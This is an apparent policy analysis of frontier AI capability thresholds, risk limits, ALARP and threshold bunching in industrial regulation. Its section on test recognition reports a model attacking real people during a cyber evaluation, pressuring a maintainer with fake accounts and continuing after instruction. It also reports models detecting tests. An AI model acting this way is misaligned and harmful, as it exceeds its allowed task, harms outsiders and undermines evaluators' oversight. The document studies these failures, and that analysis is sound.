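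The reply is a good one on measurement, and industrial law also depends on vague terms such as "reasonably practicable", which is no more exact than "significantly help". But British courts and inspectors decide what the phrase means, and a mine owner who gets it wrong can lose in court. With a capability threshold, the company that wants to release the model interprets the wording and can rewrite it afterwards. Toh and Jain want independent bodies to certify how a model is classified, because developers' own classifications are quick but unverified and legal thresholds are slow and coarse. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for outside auditors with access to confidential information, since other industries have a poor record of checking their own work.

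METR's reviewers at Anthropic were able to challenge the August conclusion because they could read the private figures behind it. But they depended on Anthropic's permission, and readers still have to take most of the evidence on trust. Access also does not make capabilities easier to measure. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

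## Why can a model's dangerous properties go unseen until after training or release?

A developer can test a model honestly and still miss a dangerous property for any of four reasons. A skill may appear without warning as models grow. The model may already have the skill, but the tests fail to elicit it. Tools, fine-tuning or extra computation may add ability after the developer has classified the model. Or the model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. Discussions of AI policy often fail to distinguish these reasons, although they require different checks, some of which are impossible before release.

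Much of the recent evidence concerns two Anthropic models. The company announced the first, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported a "striking leap" in the model's benchmark scores over the previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking skills, and they used it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. The second model, Mythos 5, followed in June.

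### Skills that appear suddenly

In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). They listed 137 examples, according to *Emergence* (2025). On tasks that test such an ability, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain scale, and then their scores climb steeply. If dangerous skills emerge this way, developers can't foresee them by testing small models.

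Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. The arithmetic is the same as for a cyberattack in which all ten steps must succeed. If a 20-token answer earns credit only when every token is right, raising the accuracy per token from 70% to 90% lifts the score from 0.08% to 12%, and 98% accuracy lifts it to 67%. Steady improvement in the underlying skill can therefore look like a sudden jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the same tasks show predictable curves under smoother measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the right token. Those measures help forecasters, but the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters for harm, because an attacker needs the whole program to work.

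Newer work suggests that scoring explains only some of the jumps. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores jumped, fell as models improved, rose and fell, varied erratically or showed no trend. Small changes in set-up also affected whether scores followed a trend. On one test of common sense, scores followed a clean trend for one research team's models but not for another's.

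Chance may account for some of the irregularity. Developers set a model's weights at random before training, and they rarely train more than one large model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) imitated repeated training runs with less compute. They took a model with half a billion weights, randomised its final layers, and retrained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 80 models scored near zero. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20%, all 80 did about as well as guessing or better.

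The split remained when the researchers used a smooth measure of error, so the scoring method can't fully explain it. A model three times as large, retrained on the 10% mixture, reliably landed in the upper group. The probability of learning a skill can therefore rise gradually with scale, even though a particular model either has the skill or lacks it. However, the models were tiny and mostly learned the format of a multiple-choice answer. Nobody has repeated the experiment with 80 frontier models, so it is unknown whether hacking works the same way.

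A check before training can predict some emergent skills, but only within a limited range. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a method that uses small models to predict whether a skill will have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much compute. That is less than the tenfold gap between the European and American compute thresholds. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports successful forecasts of when a language model would develop induction heads in individual training runs. Induction heads are simple mechanisms for continuing a repeated pattern, whereas hacking is a much more complicated skill. After training, a test can find an emergent skill before release if someone thinks to look for it.

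Anthropic looked for hacking skills in Mythos Preview, although it had not trained the model specifically to hack. Claw Times quotes the company's explanation that the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measured the jump by combining about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Extending that trend would have led to a forecast of a model this good around November.

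Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, also struggled to forecast their progress. In November 2025 it estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

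The jump Epoch AI measured was in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a known flaw. The evidence for a jump in finding flaws is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and a search on that scale with older models might also have found many of these vulnerabilities. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI also plotted scores against time, not training compute, so its review can't show whether scale or better methods caused the jump.

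### Skills that the tests fail to draw out

Sometimes a model already has a skill that a test doesn't reveal, perhaps because the tester used a poor prompt, left out a tool or allowed only one attempt. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, that models that fail without tools often succeed when given them.

How much of a model's ability a test reveals depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and organises its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites 2025 results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of real programming problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. In its research on how long a task AI can complete, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models, and it still treats its results as lower bounds on the models' abilities.

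Extra attempts can help a model more when it gets feedback. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, further attempts added 9.3 percentage points to the score when the models received no feedback, and 25.2 when they were told whether each answer was right. Even the 9.3-point gain is generous, because the researchers gave credit if any answer was correct, and a user without an answer key might not know which one to believe.

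A test can also be too easy to show how capable a model is. When GPT-5.5 appeared, some commentators thought it matched Mythos Preview at hacking. Epoch AI found that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Glasswing's participants received. Others used the right version, but on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum. Harder benchmarks published later showed a large gap between the two models.

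Nobody can check for a failure of elicitation before training, because there is no model to test. Between training and release, a developer can make such a failure much less likely by using good scaffolds, allowing many attempts, replacing tests that have become too easy and removing the safeguards that make a model refuse. After release, many users will try things that the testers didn't, and some will find skills that the tests missed.

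### Ability added after the test

A tester who ignores an available tool has under-elicited the model. If someone writes a better tool six months later, the original result is out of date, even though the test may have been sound. The same is true if a user fine-tunes the model on new examples, or if falling prices let users use far more computation on each task.

Extra computation helps because a model works by producing text, and a larger token allowance lets it write out more intermediate steps, run more programs, notice mistakes and start again. McFadyen and colleagues, who work mostly at AISI, measured the effect by raising the allowance well above what benchmarks usually permit. They ran each model five times on every task under each feedback condition.

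| Test | Usual allowance (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench, computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The average for mathematics covers only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. The software tests already had large allowances, which may be why raising them further did little. For hacking, the researchers used earlier AISI results from ten models on 71 challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit, so the tests did not establish how well any of them could do. Newer models also tend to score higher at large allowances. A laboratory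 that keeps the same allowance from year to year may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

A check before training can't catch any of this. Before release, a developer can test at several allowances and publish the whole curve, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. If the curve is still rising at the largest allowance, readers know that the final score is a lower bound. But no test before release can include a tool that doesn't exist yet. Measuring what a model can do with newer tools requires repeated testing after release, which will come too late for a model with published weights because the developer can't take back the copies.

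### Models that recognise a test

Test environments often contain clues that they are artificial, and recent models look for these clues. In one AISI simulation, Mythos 5's written reasoning treated a website's security certificate as proof that the site was real. In another, it dismissed the certificate as part of the simulation.

A model that recognises it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. If it suspects that its conduct is being judged, it may act more carefully than it would in normal use, so the test makes it look safer than it is. If it believes the people it is attacking are fictional, it may act more recklessly, so the test may overstate the danger. Believing that the people are fictional is itself harmful if the belief is wrong, as it was in July 2026.

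UK AISI asked several models to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data, with internet access on and some safety filters off. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs a model had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious of these, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it called the people involved "personas". AISI found no resulting harm.

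The institute then tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Starting from this edited summary, they either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

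With about four added pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every sample the researchers observed, even with 16 additions. When they then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A safety test made up only of questions would have made this model look safer than it was.

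Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 0.3% for Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 and zero for Claude Opus 5.5. However, the later Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose 45% of the time when researchers asked afterwards. The experiment therefore can't show whether the newer models are safer or better at spotting the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that the simulation's responses were made up.

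The investigation covers only hacking exercises and relies heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not be accurate. The researchers conclude that false justifications like those Mythos 5 gave can also make a model's behaviour harder to oversee.

These results also show a limit of capability thresholds. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it had already described the model as the most capable it had evaluated on hacking tasks. The July test showed how readily the model would use those skills on people outside its task, which a threshold based only on capability does not measure.

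There is no way to check before training how a model will behave when it recognises a test. Checks before release can catch some of this behaviour if testers use realistic scenarios, watch the model's actions as well as its answers, and treat a perfect score with caution when the model suspects it is being tested. The most direct evidence comes from monitoring real work. Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before opening it to wider use by its own staff, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute still wants tests before deployment, but it would put more weight on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some more ordinary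 faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may also appear only in real use.

### When the legal triggers fall

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary code. All three count only training compute, and none imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model. California's threshold also covers only the making of a model.

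Mythos Preview is an example. Anthropic has not published the model's training compute, so the first row of the table is conditional.

| Date | What happened | Trigger that would fall here |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training, date not public | Anthropic plans and begins the run | California's compute threshold, if Anthropic intends to exceed 10²⁶ operations; Europe's two-week deadline for notification, once it knows the total will pass 10²⁵ |
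| 31 December 2025 | The calendar year before release ends | California's revenue threshold for 2026 |
| 24 February 2026 | An early version goes to Anthropic's staff | Anthropic's own capability thresholds, which need a model to test |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces the model and gives selected organisations access | California's report on a new model |
| After 7 April | AISI publishes its tests of the model's hacking skills | None |
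| 11 June 2026 | Epoch AI estimates that the model is seven months ahead of trend | None |
| Any later date | A user adds a better tool or a larger token allowance | None |

The compute triggers could bring Anthropic under the law before anyone knew that the model would be good at hacking, but outsiders can't tell when a developer meets them. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found no training-compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed models in its sample, including all those from 2026.

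Anthropic could not apply its thresholds to the finished model until much later. Even then, they might not have caught the skill that worried the company most, since even its July policy has no threshold specifically for hacking. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirmed a significant improvement on multi-step attacks, but that finding triggered no legal duty.

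The law does not address the compute a model uses after training, and this gap matters most for models below the training threshold. Ansari gives the hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length and try repeatedly. If these numbers are roughly right for some dangerous skill, a model could have that skill and still be a factor of ten below even the European threshold. A model above the threshold is already covered, but no additional duty applies when users begin using a hundred times as much compute on each task.

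Legislators couldn't fix this by adding the compute used to run a model to the training total. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations to produce 10 million tokens. It would take five million tasks of that size to reach 10²⁵ operations. A combined total would mostly measure how much a model is used, so it could bring a harmless homework assistant with many users under regulation but would barely increase when one determined hacker used a model.

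A duty based on computation per task would track the danger more closely, but someone would have to monitor how people use the model. Ansari assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI in use and finds that companies already operate the basic technology for fifteen of them. Monitoring individual requests raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not, and none of the twenty would be adequate against a capable government that ran the model itself.

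## Could AI be held to a numerical risk limit or an ALARP test?

A developer that releases a model accepts some chance that the model will contribute to serious harm. Capability thresholds don't define how large a chance is acceptable. A numerical risk limit would set a maximum probability for harm of a given severity. Under an ALARP test, the developer would have to take every precaution unless its cost was grossly out of proportion to its benefit. Both approaches usually require estimating the probability of harms that have mostly never happened.

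### Using a risk limit to set capability thresholds

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues proposed using risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds. A regulator or developer would first set a limit, for example that a model must not raise the yearly chance of criminals causing $1 billion in damage by more than one percentage point. Analysts would then map the ways a model could lead to that harm and estimate how capable it could become before the risk passed the limit. That level of capability would become the threshold, and the developer would test its models against it.

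A limit stated in deaths or dollars applies the same standard to hacking as to biology. Developers that set each capability threshold separately may accept far more risk in one domain than in the other without noticing. A limit also commits a company in advance. Once the company has a finished model to sell, it has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk estimate should not by itself decide whether a model is released, because the estimates are too unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the necessary information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers and weaknesses in national defences. A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate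 the risk at different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that none of them controls the overall estimate. For now, exceeding the limit might trigger further tests or a notice to the regulator, and the estimate would be one of several considerations in the release decision.

This objection concerns the quality of the estimates, so it would weaken if they improved. Researchers have since tried to improve them.

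### A model of ransomware losses

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, ten-person gangs attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the gang can demand payment. The model multiplies the number of gangs, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Without AI, the best estimates give

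10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The researchers multiplied the chances of completing each step, such as breaking in, gaining an administrator's rights and encrypting the files, to get the 6.4% chance of success. The number of attempts is partly guesswork, because gangs don't publish their failures. The researchers calculated 150 attempts a year from a gang's working hours, 350 from known successes and 400 from the income a gang would need to stay motivated, and settled on 200.

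To account for AI, the researchers asked how each quantity would change if the attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine security experts answered for the ransomware case in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The researchers also had a language model play five different experts, which let them cover all nine scenarios. They then drew 100,000 random combinations from the simulated experts' answers for ransomware.

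| AI available to the gangs | Yearly losses, low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that reliably solves all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For the models of late 2025, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. The human experts expected much larger increases from AI than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Some inputs also have little connection to the benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge, for example, that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

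The AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected losses fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

The seven ASSURANCE teams' estimates of how many people an ammonia accident would kill differed by up to a hundredfold. The 200-fold range for ransomware comes from a single team's model, so it does not include disagreement between teams. Another team might choose different attack steps or benchmarks and get a result outside that range.

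In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using larger Bayesian networks to model more of the surrounding conditions. These networks are diagrams that link variables by probabilities, so evidence about one variable, such as how convincing AI-written phishing emails are, updates the estimates for the others. They can include defences as well as attackers' abilities, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

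There is no agreed method for holding AI to a numerical risk limit or an ALARP test. Developers following the European Union's code of practice must use "state of the art" risk modelling, but the code does not define the term, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what it means. Most current models assume that their inputs vary independently, which is rarely justified. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs, any of which might be linked. As criminals adopt AI, researchers also have fewer attacks carried out without it to use as a baseline.

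### Fifty deaths, but how often?

Even with a perfect risk model, regulators would need to choose a limit, and there are few proposals. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives an illustrative limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That would permit such damage about once a decade. In American aviation, the limit for failures that prevent a plane from flying and landing safely is one per billion flight hours. The 2025 paper found no AI developer that had explicitly set a limit of this kind.

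California's SB 53 sets a severity threshold but no tolerable probability, so it provides only half of a numerical risk limit. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. HSE's criterion for societal risk also starts at 50 deaths, but it adds a maximum frequency of once in 5,000 years. Under SB 53, a developer that estimated a 1 in 100 chance of such an event and one that estimated 1 in a million would both have to describe their assessments, but neither estimate would determine whether the developer could go ahead.

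A definition based on single events can also miss harm that accumulates. In the ransomware model, yearly losses could pass $1 billion even though a typical successful attack costs less than $1 million.

If legislators did add a probability, they would have to decide whether to limit the risk to each person or the risk of the whole event. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an event that kills one million people, and that all 8 billion people in the world are equally exposed. Each person's yearly risk of death is

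1/1,000 × 1,000,000/8,000,000,000 = 1.25 in 10 million.

That risk is an eighth of the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. Yet the event would kill 1,000 people a year on average, and it is five times as frequent as HSE's criterion allows for an accident that kills 50.

The individual figure looks safe because it spreads the deaths over the whole world. A limit of one in a million a year for each person would allow an event that killed a million people every 125 years. HSE's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, would allow four such events every five years. These limits make sense for a chemical plant, where the people living nearby bear most of the danger. A widely available AI model has no such group, since someone can use it to cause harm almost anywhere. Societal risk is the relevant measure because it counts how often the event happens, however many people share the exposure.

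Legislators could not simply copy an industrial limit for societal risk. HSE's criterion sets the same limit for 50 deaths as for a million. The Dutch formula, 10⁻³/N², where N is the number of deaths, sets a stricter limit for larger accidents, but for a million deaths that limit is once in 10¹⁵ years, which nobody could check. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which acceptable yearly frequencies for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

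A limit for AI would also have to cover the whole industry. If 20 developers each created a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of a disaster, the world could expect one about every 250 years. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that if developers measure only the risk a new model adds to what is already available, total risk can rise undetected. Ten successive models that each add a chance of 1 in 10,000 could all pass a limit set at that level, but together they would add about 1 in 1,000.

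### The case for ALARP

An ALARP test would avoid some of these problems because it depends on what else a developer could do to reduce the risk, as well as on how large the risk is. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, see risk assessment as a promising method for frontier AI and use ALARP for the risks that remain. They object that many proposed safety arguments for AI begin with a finished model and rest on tests that found nothing wrong. Engineers make an aircraft safe by reducing its dangers throughout the design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence that it is safe.

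For AI, that would mean looking for precautions at every stage. A developer worried about biological weapons might alter the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and add safeguards against the requests that still get through. The ALARP test would determine when the developer could stop adding precautions.

If human extinction counts as an infinite harm, then even a negligible chance of it is an infinite risk, and no model could pass. Feakins and colleagues address this problem with ALARP, which they say lets a developer release a model despite the remaining risk if reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate.

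That answer works only if the improvement has a finite value. If extinction is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability is infinitely valuable, and no cost could be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to keep adding precautions forever.

If extinction is given a very large but finite monetary value, a tiny probability of it need not dominate the calculation. At £2 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people come to £16 quadrillion. A precaution that reduced the yearly chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth £16 million a year, and with a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £160 million a year on it. This calculation leaves out future generations, and nobody can measure a change of one in a billion.

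An AI version of ALARP would also need an upper limit on risk, like HSE's. Without one, a developer could justify releasing an extremely dangerous model by arguing that making it safer would cost too much.

### Good practice, costs and a capable assessor

British inspectors start from established good practice, and frontier AI has less of it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that frontier AI lacks the industry standards from which engineers elsewhere derive safety requirements. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. A regulator could still require precautions that leading developers already use, such as filters for dangerous requests and protection against theft of model weights.

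It is harder to estimate how much those precautions reduce risk. Engineers know from long experience how often a shut-off valve fails, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the evidence on AI safeguards as severely limited, because many of the safeguards are recent and some have no sustained record in real use. With so little good practice to rely on, an ALARP test for AI would depend heavily on estimates that are still poor.

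A developer can work out what a precaution costs, such as the expense of running a filter or the sales lost to a month's delay, but what the precaution is worth depends on those estimates. Suppose a new safeguard would reduce the losses in the ransomware model by a tenth, and the disproportion factor is 3. The developer would have to spend up to $2.6 million a year on the safeguard under the low estimate for late-2025 AI, and up to $525 million under the high estimate. A safeguard that cost $50 million would therefore be compulsory only under the high estimate.

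The calculation is easier when a model has one defined job. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the ALARP test to complex models, including neural networks, in safety-critical engineering. An engineer in that field can compare the harm from wrong outputs with the new model's benefits and with the results of alternative methods. A general-purpose model has too many uses for a single comparison.

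ALARP also needs an assessor who can challenge the developer's figures. In safety engineering, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and at an AI company that is the company itself. Inspectors and courts can overrule a chemical operator, whereas METR needed Anthropic's permission to examine its figures. A capable assessor may be the easiest of ALARP's three requirements to meet, since it takes legal powers and funding more than new science. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would be a start, though only for the largest developers.

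### False precision and unstated limits

Critics of numerical limits worry that a calculated risk of 1 in 12,000 looks like a measurement even if the analysts could have defended 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the result they want and make it look scientific. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that developers already do this without numbers, because society has not agreed on a tolerable risk from AI and they can borrow the language of nuclear and military safety for thresholds that nobody can verify.

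*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a reasonable standard, but the ransomware model would probably not meet it because the human and simulated experts disagreed widely.

One argument for a numerical limit is that a company accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes one down. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a developer whose release raises the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon by 0.01%. The developer has accepted that increase even if nobody calculated it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because readers could only infer the tolerance from the company's capability thresholds. Without numbers, people may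 also fail to notice that they disagree. Two directors might both approve a "low" risk when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in a million. Murray and colleagues publish their uncertain figures partly so that experts can find where they disagree.

The reply is a good argument for publishing a limit, but the estimates are still too inaccurate to enforce one. Legislators could require developers to state the highest yearly probability they would accept for an event on the scale SB 53 describes, and to explain how their capability thresholds keep the risk below it. A calculated risk below the limit would not be enough to permit release. Even if an inspector couldn't tell whether a model met a limit of 1 in 100, the public could object that the limit was far too high.

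## Do industrial operators keep themselves just below thresholds?

Under the Seveso Directive, an operator with 10.2 tonnes of chlorine has lower-tier duties, while one with 9.8 tonnes has none. The smaller store is hardly any safer but is cheaper to run, so an operator just above the threshold has a reason to get rid of half a tonne. If many operators do so, more sites will hold just under 10 tonnes than would without the threshold, an excess that economists call "bunching".

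A rule may still be working when operators bunch just below its threshold, since a smaller stock of chlorine can do less harm. But the rest of the chlorine may have gone somewhere with less supervision, or the operator may have changed only the paperwork.

### Counting the excess

Researchers can't observe how many sites would hold 9.5 tonnes without the threshold, so they estimate it. They plot how many sites hold each quantity, leave out quantities near the threshold, and fit a smooth curve to the rest. They then extend the curve across the gap to estimate how many sites to expect there. In an invented example, the curve predicts 40 sites in the band just below the 10-tonne threshold, but the researchers find 70, an excess of 30.

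If operators are cutting their holdings to stay below 10 tonnes, the 30 extra sites below that threshold should be matched by a shortfall above it. If the curve also predicts 60 sites between 10 and 13 tonnes and only 30 exist, the shortfall equals the excess. That suggests that 30 operators who would otherwise have held slightly more than 10 tonnes reduced their holdings to below it.

If there is an excess of sites just below a threshold but no matching shortfall just above it, the excess may have a cause other than avoidance. If a popular tank held 9.5 tonnes, many sites would sit just below a 10-tonne threshold whatever the law required. Regulators also sometimes fit a threshold to existing practice. The EPA's 500-pound threshold is about the weight of one full drum, so sites might cluster near it only because companies buy chemicals by the drum. Data from before a threshold existed can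 help rule out such explanations.

### What firms change to get below a threshold

Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant is a "major source" if it could emit at least 100 US tons (about 91 tonnes) of a pollutant a year. In some heavily polluted areas the threshold is 25 or 10 tons. Major sources face tighter standards and more frequent permit renewals, and some must pay for pollution cuts elsewhere.

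*Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025) uses permit data on 46,348 facilities in nine states, almost half of them in Illinois. It reports substantial bunching below the thresholds and concludes that many large firms shrink to avoid regulation. An index of enforcement actions was half a standard deviation higher for major sources, the facilities above the threshold, so firms below it also escape some scrutiny. The results are preliminary, and the researchers have not published a count of the firms that bunch. Their model suggests that, apart from random variation, the smallest plant willing to be a major source could emit about 124 tons a year, so a plant that would otherwise settle at 110 tons does better by staying at 100.

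The legal threshold applies to what a plant could emit, which engineers calculate from its design, its pollution controls and any limit on its operating hours. On average, facilities near the threshold emitted roughly a fifth of that potential. A firm can therefore reduce its potential emissions without reducing its pollution. Suppose a plant would emit 150 tons if it ran all 8,760 hours of the year, but it runs only 2,000 hours and emits 34 tons. If it accepts a permit limit of 5,000 hours, its potential emissions fall to 86 tons and its actual emissions stay the same. The limit still has some value because the plant would need a new permit to run more than 5,000 hours a year. Ozaltun and colleagues have not yet established whether the avoidance they found benefits the environment.

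A reporting threshold can also distort what the public knows about pollution. In Massachusetts, a facility has to report its toxic releases only if it manufactures, processes or uses enough of a chemical. Suppose reporting begins at 10,000 pounds a year, and a factory uses 10,200 pounds of a solvent and releases 1,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, releases 970 and files no report. Its reported releases have fallen by 1,000 pounds, although it released only 30 pounds less than the year before.

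*What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) estimated that up to 40% of the decline in reported toxic releases in Massachusetts may have come from facilities that did not report because of the thresholds. An analyst who ranked facilities into four groups without accounting for behaviour around the thresholds could misplace them up to 45% of the time. These are upper estimates, and they don't show that the facilities meant to escape reporting. A factory may use less solvent because it has lost a customer or found a safer substitute.

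The evidence of intent is stronger in a third case, also from Massachusetts, where the party responsible for a chemical spill must hire a licensed contractor to assess it. From 1993 to 2014, the contractor scored each site's severity, and a score of 350 or more generally brought closer state oversight of the clean-up. Clients had a reason to want a lower score, and so did contractors, who often scored and cleaned up a site for a fixed price and kept whatever they saved. Some contractors advertised their success in getting sites into the less serious tier.

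Marion and West (2024), in *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation*, fitted a curve to the scores of 11,347 sites, leaving out a range around the threshold. They chose the width of that range by testing which width best predicted data they had held back. More sites than the curve predicted scored between 325 and 349 points, and fewer scored between 350 and 399. The curve predicted that 6.69% of the sites, or about 760, would score between 350 and 399, but about 300 fewer did. Contractors had therefore apparently marked down some 40% of the sites that belonged in that range.

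The excess spans 25 points because the score sheet assigns points in large steps. For example, a potential route for contamination through groundwater adds 100 points and a likely or confirmed one adds 150, so a contractor can't easily aim for exactly 349.

One part of the sheet lets contractors add or subtract up to 50 points for unusual conditions at a site. On average, these adjustments were close to zero for sites that scored up to 300. They became increasingly negative as scores approached 350, then changed abruptly at the threshold. Setting them all to zero would have put 13% more sites in the more serious tier, and removing every kind of manipulation would have put over 20% more there. Almost all the adjustments that moved a site across the threshold moved it down. Contractors who were only correcting a crude formula would have moved sites across in both directions.

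The lower scores affected clean-ups. Sites just below the threshold were substantially less likely to end up clean enough to pose "no significant risk", and more likely to end up with restrictions on land use. Contractors marked sites down more often in neighbourhoods with lower incomes and property values. One possible reason is that a thorough clean-up raises land values less there, so the polluter gains less from it. In 2014 the state replaced the score with a few yes-or-no criteria, and the share of sites in the less serious tier fell substantially.

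### From pollution rules to chemical stores

None of these three studies examines a Seveso tonnage threshold. Ozaltun and colleagues list the directive among other size-based environmental rules, but their data come from American air permits. The reporting threshold Bennear studies is the most similar, since it is also a quantity of a chemical, but it applies to the amount a facility handles over a year, whereas Seveso's apply to the largest amount present at one time.

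The numbers of sites in the two Seveso tiers don't show whether operators keep themselves just below thresholds either. Wood (2011), summarising work for the European Commission, reports about 8,500 sites under the previous directive, roughly half of them in the lower tier. By 2022 the lower tier's share was 57%. Operators who cut their stocks to leave the upper tier would increase that share, but so would many new small sites or a change in how the law classifies chemicals.

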